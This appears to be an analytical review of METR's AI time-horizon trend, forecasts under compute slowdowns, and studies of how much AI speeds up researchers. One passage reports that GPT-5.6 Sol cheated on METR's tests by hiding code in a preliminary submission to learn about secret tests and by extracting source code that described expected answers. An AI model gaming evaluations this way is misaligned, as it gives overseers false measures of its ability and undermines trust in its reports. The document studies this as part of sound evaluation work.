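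METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. It reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* had not appeared. The 27-hour figure is close to the median of Cotra's January forecast, although that forecast was for the older tasks.

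The 27-hour figure is lower than the doubling time implies. A one-hour horizon in early 2025 that doubled every 3.6 months would have passed 50 hours by November 2026. The new tasks may be harder for models than older ones of the same length, so a forecaster should not simply add the 27 hours to the old chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a press description of the new level as about a working week, but 27 hours is between three and four eight-hour days.

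If the time horizon kept doubling at the new rate from 27 hours, it would reach one working month about nine and a half months later, in late summer 2027. Under the original trend, it would have done so around 2030. The 2027 date is only an extrapolation, and slower growth in compute could change it.

Long tasks also take a lot of labor to measure. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and the human times in the November set are mostly estimates.

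### Tasks that need judgment

Tests with checkable answers leave out much of what a research scientist does, such as choosing a question or judging whether an argument is sound. METR has begun to test these abilities separately. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release on five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test in which models rate conceptual arguments. The November update reported that models were worse than people at scoring the quality of philosophical arguments.

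In another task, models design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers grade the designs. The task is close to METR's own work, so the graders know what a useful design looks like. The task also requires a model to decide what is worth measuring, which no automatic test can check.

Press accounts gave different impressions of the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal quotes METR as rating Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The accounts may be compatible, since a design could come close to an acceptable standard without being one that METR would choose to run. But someone who read only the first account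 would miss a year of improvement, which matters at least as much for forecasting as the current level.

It is hard to tell how fast models are improving at judgment, because METR has few tasks that test it and a grade relative to a standard has no natural unit like hours. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is harder to study and especially hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, which is a reason to expect judgment to lag behind coding. The evidence so far fits that expectation but does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

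### Errors in the human times

All time horizons depend on METR's figures for how long the tasks take people, and those figures are noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the longest tasks in the set, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. A rough correction for this noise reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, though the size of the correction is very uncertain.

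*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, accounted for several of these problems together. METR's calculation treats the human times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Including uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

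The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves every model's horizon equally, which shifts the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. METR uses the same reasoning to answer complaints about precision. Kwa writes that he cannot say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that the paper's main aim was to estimate the long-run trend.

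Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose METR measures one-hour tasks correctly but believes that eight-hour tasks take 16 hours. A model series that appears to go from one hour to 16 in 16 months, doubling every four months, has actually gone from one hour to eight, doubling every 5.3 months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent speedup in 2025, because most of the long tasks lack measured human times. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias in the opposite direction, which the public data cannot rule out. If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

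The time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though this record was better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% time horizon. Across the alternative curves that METR tried, estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions are public reduced the model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

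Equal ratios on the scale may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's successors crossed that range in 2023 and 2024, so METR's chart probably overstates progress in those years relative to 2025.

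The largest uncertainty for forecasts is how the time horizon will grow beyond the existing data. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable growth curves fit version 1.1 about equally well and then diverge widely. METR prefers a steady exponential because it fitted the period up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at some date. But Kwa accepts an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI that could do anything people can do, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. He notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, the assumption about how much easier each successive doubling becomes can move the date of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Measurements so far provide little evidence about what that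 assumption should be.

### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while real projects are often neither. In its original study, METR scored its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at similar rates on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without changing its trend much, though none of METR's tasks is as messy as a long project that several people share.

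Horizons also differ greatly by field. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The link between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI does not hold everywhere. A freelance job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work, but on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success, which Kwa says he still cannot explain.

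Automatic grading can overstate how useful a model's work is. METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. A model passes if its proposed code change gets through a set of automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by humans that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

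The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes were only verbose or ignored the project's style, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

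METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Scores by the maintainers' standard also seemed to rise more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points less per year, but the evidence was weak. When METR included only the models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

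Newer models still show a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that the gap between benchmark and real-world time horizons is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their employees' tasks. It estimates that the real-world horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Converting the same models' ECI scores into METR time horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long.

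Naam's comparison is good evidence that tidy tasks overstate reliability at work, but an 80% horizon on real tasks can be short for reasons other than their length. One reason, which Naam lists among the objections to his analysis, is that some tasks are impossible. Suppose, as an illustration, that 15% of the tasks employees hand to an AI are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. The AI would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like the one for Opus 4.6, that requirement alone would cut the measured horizon about tenfold, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

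Some models also pass tests by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

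The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, but counting them as failures might understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR adds that its instructions to an agent can affect how often the agent cheats. Reviewers also have to detect the cheating, and a model that hid it well would be given too long a horizon.

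METR's main reply to these criticisms is that people read more into the time horizon than it measures. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand over all tasks shorter than 12 hours, because some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may run into more complicated problems that take people longer to fix. Kwa writes that converting a time horizon into a research speedup would require records of how long people spend instructing an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves.

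## What slower growth in computation would do to the time horizon

Extending METR's trend line assumes that whatever has lengthened the time horizon will continue at the same rate. Growing compute is part of the cause, and limits on money, power and chips may slow that growth before 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that converts a forecast of compute into a forecast of the time horizon.

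### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations. In the first, the 50% time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the compute multiplier from better methods, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. Economists use the same equation for research in general, but usually with labor as the input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this in its simplest model. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead because they assume that a shortage of experiments, rather than of researchers, limits progress.

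Four steps lead from these equations to the forecast:

1. The growth rate of the horizon equals ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A). Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A lags behind E, this fraction rises and methods improve faster. If A gets ahead, the fraction falls and they improve more slowly. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At recent rates of compute growth, half of any adjustment takes only months.
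3. If developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate g. The horizon then grows at the rate ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of g.

If that multiple stays the same, halving the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale also halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute growth slowed from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to 14.

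Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the multiple is about 0.89. If compute grew 4-fold a year, the horizon would then grow about 3.4-fold a year (4^0.89), close to the 3.3-fold growth implied by METR's original seven-month doubling time.

### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

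The model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. The predicted delay is two years for a one-week horizon and seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability.

A simpler case shows why the delays differ so much. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2.3 hours in August 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 40 hours, or one working week, in January 2028. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves in that month, and the 80% horizon is always a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Claude Opus 4.6.

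| Horizon reached | Old trend | Compute growth halves in January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week, 50% | January 2028 | January 2028 | none |
| One working month, 50% | March 2029 | May 2030 | 14 months |
| One working month, 80% | February 2031 | April 2034 | 3.1 years |
| One working year, 50% | April 2031 | August 2034 | 3.3 years |

Halving the growth rate doubles the time remaining when the slowdown begins. Long horizons and high reliability are furthest away then, so they are delayed the most. The one-month delay in this example is much shorter than the four years that Whitfill and colleagues found, which suggests that growth in OpenAI's projection eventually falls by far more than half.

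### Why a correlation is not enough

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* relates the two indicators more directly by plotting METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, the time horizon on the fitted line rises by a factor of 10^0.694, or about five. When the fit includes only the four GPT models with data, the factor is 3.2.

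But almost the same result would appear if compute had no effect on the horizon. Frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and the horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year on the original trend. Anything that grows 3.3-fold a year will rise about 5.5-fold in the time compute takes to rise tenfold. Over the same years, developers also hired more researchers, collected better data and improved their training methods, and the horizon would correlate with all of these.

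The post is open about this problem. Its example is Qwen2 72B, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Horizons also correlated better with release dates than with compute, which is what one would expect if other things were improving too. (A commenter offered another explanation. METR mostly tests the best models of their time, and a sample with more variation in size might show a stronger link with compute.)

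Such a line can predict later models badly. The post extended it to tasks that would take a person 100 years and arrived at about 10^35 FLOP of training compute. At 10^27 FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the same slope gives a horizon of three hours at most, but the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

Separating the effect of compute from that of methods requires models that differ in compute but share methods. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers trained several sizes in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope relating horizon to compute explained about 91% of the variation within the two families. This rose to 95% after they corrected for Meta having trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the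 same amount of text.

With the slope of 0.454 given above, ten times the compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold if methods stay the same. The rest of the fivefold increase in the simple regression presumably comes from methods that improved while compute grew. Using the same slope, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

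This is much better evidence than the simple regression, but it comes from only two families, and the benefit of extra compute seemed to shrink for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for shrinking benefits, their estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Fithian also found that AI gets through the range from 2 to 30 minutes unusually easily, which is another reason to doubt that one slope holds for all task lengths.

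The comparison also tests only the first equation. Because it holds methods fixed, it can show compute's direct effect on the horizon but not whether compute is what improves methods. With λ/β at 0.95, about half of the horizon's growth comes through compute's effect on methods. If something other than experiments also improves methods, a compute slowdown would slow the horizon's growth less than the model predicts.

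### The faster trend of 2026

Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers make progress ever faster without more chips. The model also depends on steady growth in the time horizon, which METR no longer finds. If the doubling time falls from seven months to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, compute growth would have to rise from 4-fold to about 15-fold a year under the model.

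Compute has grown much more slowly than that. Allowing for better chips, OpenAI's projected spending on experiments and training in 2025 would buy about 2.4 times as much computation as its 2024 spending did. Anthropic's total spending has grown about fourfold a year, but this includes the cost of serving customers. The time horizon has therefore been growing much faster than it would have under its old relationship with compute.

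Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the change, since ErnestScribbler found that they moved the doubling time by less than 10%. But the break looks smaller in the horizons themselves. Cotra calculated in early 2026 that the old trend would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November, on tasks that may have been harder.

One explanation is that developers changed how they used their compute. *METR Time Horizons* points out that reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it quickly without raising total spending much. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months, instead of every seven, would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend predicted. But once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it cannot keep growing faster than the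 total. The old relationship might then return, starting from a higher level. Reasoning models also use more inference compute for each answer, which neither of the model's equations includes.

AI research labor may also have sped up the growth in time horizons, but the timing fits poorly. Horizons were already growing faster in 2024 and 2025, while Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's measured research work as late as February 2026. AI's part in research grew most in 2026, but the horizon trend shows no further speedup that year. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the November figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This comparison is weak evidence because the two figures come from different tasks.

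Other measurements point more strongly to AI labor. METR concluded that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

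Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding labor to the second equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation counts only human researchers, but AI could make research labor grow much faster. With the same constants, effective labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year.

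This requirement is demanding. If all of Kwa's estimated 2.8-fold labor uplift had arrived in a single year, it would combine with staff growth to increase labor about 4.5-fold, and AI would have to multiply labor by another 2.8 every following year. The constants are also uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of an economic model to data from four AI companies and got divergent answers about how well labor can substitute for compute. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham cite that paper as a reason progress might slow, but also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

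The slowdown is still largely untested. The largest published training runs have fallen behind the old trend since early 2025, but that record is incomplete and omits most of the compute included in the model. In OpenAI's projection, growth does not slow until about 2028.

Several of the milestones in the original forecast may have passed before any slowdown in compute growth. At the current pace, public models would reach a one-month horizon in late summer 2027, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to affect. They would reach a horizon of one working year around October 2028. If compute growth halved in January 2028 and the horizon's growth halved with it, the doubling time would return to about seven months and models would reach the one-year horizon in mid-2029. If the boost from reinforcement learning also ran out then, the doubling time would be about 14 months and models would reach that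 horizon near the end of 2030.

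## Measuring whether AI makes researchers faster

Whether AI labor can make up for slower growth in compute depends on how much more researchers accomplish with AI than without it. Nobody can watch the same person do the same work both ways, so evaluators withhold AI from people at random, estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI, or ask people how much AI helps them.

### The 2025 trial

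*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task.

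For tasks in the AI group, programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens, reported how long each task took and received $150 an hour.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. With AI, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. (The raw difference was 34%, but the AI group happened to contain somewhat harder tasks, judging by the programmers' own predictions, and the researchers corrected for this.)

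The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists whom METR asked were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

In the screen recordings, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code.

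Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help. They also knew their projects very well, which made them hard to speed up, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The AI tools were unreliable, did worse in large and complicated projects, and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works. Few of these conditions apply to someone starting a small new program, and the researchers warned against generalizing the result to such work.

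The slowdown is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers, because the tools in the trial used models with time horizons of about an hour or less, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The lasting result is that participants were wrong about whether AI was helping them, even though most had used language models for tens to hundreds of hours and their predictions of which tasks would take longest were fairly good.

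The programmers thought they took 20% less time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If someone who reports working twice as fast today makes the same proportional error, they are working about 1.3 times as fast. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, but it is a good reason not to take self-reported gains at face value.

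### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time returning programmers took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

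METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

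Suppose AI halves the time for three of a programmer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. It then saves 15% of the programmer's time. If the programmer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the trial will find no effect.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and had trouble reporting how long each task took.

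The problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or letting each person use AI on all tasks or on none. The second design would give people less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of AI's keenest users would probably decline to take part.

The refusals show that programmers value AI, but they do not prove that it makes them faster. Many participants in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down, and some said that working with AI took less effort. People may be reluctant to give up a tool because it makes work easier, even if the work takes just as long.

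### Three ways to be faster

Even a perfect trial would have to settle which tasks to time, because people change what they work on once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before they had AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current work would take them without AI.
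- Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output is for the same working time.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a code change takes but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, they finish four documents and eight code changes.

The old work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value depends on how useful the extra code changes are. If value is √(documents × code changes), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

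The three measures diverge further when AI speeds up one kind of work a lot. METR's second example has code changes that take five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Researchers studying the pace of AI development want the middle row, but the figures people collect often correspond to the bottom one. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the order of the rows from a model in which people choose tasks to produce the most value. The result also requires people to know how much AI helps with each task, which METR's own trial gives reason to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord criticized the model's assumptions about value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Cunningham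 and Whitfill acknowledged the simplifications but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

The gap is largest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose an engineer takes one hour with AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The uplift on that task is 40x, but the engineer would never have spent 40 hours on a dashboard, so the gain in value is much smaller.

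### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Amy Deng of METR tried a method that does not require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts of work that seven METR staff members did in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person and day, Deng calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI.

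Deng estimated the time spent with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, Deng had GPT-5 read a condensed transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Deng told GPT-5 to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

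The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time, although some of the additional work may not be worth much.

Deng treats each factor as an upper bound on the person's real gain, mainly because it measures uplift on new tasks. For one staff member, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. If all of that work had been worthless, the true gain would have been about half the measured one. GPT-5's time estimates also tended to be too long compared with 34 human estimates. GPT-5 estimated how long a typical experienced engineer would take, but METR's staff would probably have been faster because they mostly do tasks they specialize in.

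The transcripts also leave out meetings and other time spent without Claude Code, so the gain over a whole day is usually smaller. Deng calls the bound soft because a person could gain more from other AI tools, though this seemed unlikely for the people in the study. Epoch AI likewise treats its AI-judged estimates for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

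Such a bound is more useful the lower it is. A factor of 1.5 would rule out AI having doubled someone's productivity, but a factor of 13 rules out very little.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheap and can cover AI models that only a company's own staff can use. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. This fits the idea that people spend some of the time they save on less valuable tasks.

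For March 2025, the median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3. METR's trial was running then, and its participants also believed they were faster. The trial shows how easily such a memory could be mistaken, though it does not prove the survey respondents wrong, because the two groups did different work.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking that its staff knew about the trial and adjusted their answers to be more realistic, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also looked into seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was not representative.

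Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have attracted more attention because they are among the few public sources on how much its newest models help AI researchers. When 16 staff members assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for its February 2026 release, they reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast released that month that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20%. The two estimates may measure different things, since a company's progress also depends on compute and work that AI does not speed up.

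The best-known figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Technical staff reported an average gain of about fourfold over working without AI. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. A survey about two months earlier had found a twofold gain, but the increase is weak evidence of how much better Mythos was, because the two surveys differed greatly in size and Anthropic had published little about how it conducted the poll.

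Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously but did not equate it with faster progress. In the first weeks of internal use, staff said several times that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into these reports and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, Mythos had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

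### METR's criticism of the February survey

Anthropic also asked the 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied on the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) argues that the answers were too weak for that purpose.

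The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's framing might have made people underrate the model. The survey was introduced as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that Anthropic did not expect within three months.

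Five people initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic asked those five, but not the others, to clarify their answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR published two versions of its review. The original criticized Anthropic for counting that missing response as a no, and the updated version drops this criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

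METR had no specific reason to think that Anthropic had pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on answers that suggest high risk can only shift the result toward lower risk. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any key field.

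Anthropic had earlier asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up on these answers but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

The next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, included a more extensive survey about Mythos. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out a very large gap between what staff thought Mythos could already do and what they thought it would probably do within three months. Most did not expect it to fully replace an entry-level colleague. They thought it would probably manage clearly defined week-long tasks, and were almost evenly divided about ambiguous ones. Such forecasts depend on how much people expect the surrounding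 software to improve, so they are even harder to check than reports of current productivity.

### What a true fourfold gain would imply

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had not explained what its fourfold gain meant. In the most literal reading, Anthropic would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up completely and having its technical employees do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup serial labor acceleration.

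It is worth much more than having four times as many employees, for the reason Cotra gave when comparing longer working days with larger teams. A third reading is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is METR's uplift on new tasks. An employee who answers "4×" could mean any of the three.

METR's survey of 349 workers suggests that careful wording may not solve this problem. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked how long the same work would have taken one person without AI. METR expected higher answers to the first question because the copies would have to coordinate with each other. The answers were not clearly higher, so respondents may have based both answers on the same rough impression.

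Greenblatt calculated what the literal reading would imply, using his formula for how labor and compute contribute to research. With R&D compute fixed, employees who work four times as fast improve methods 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which gives

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.8.

Greenblatt puts the result at 1.75, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. He also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give results of about 1.3 and 2.1.

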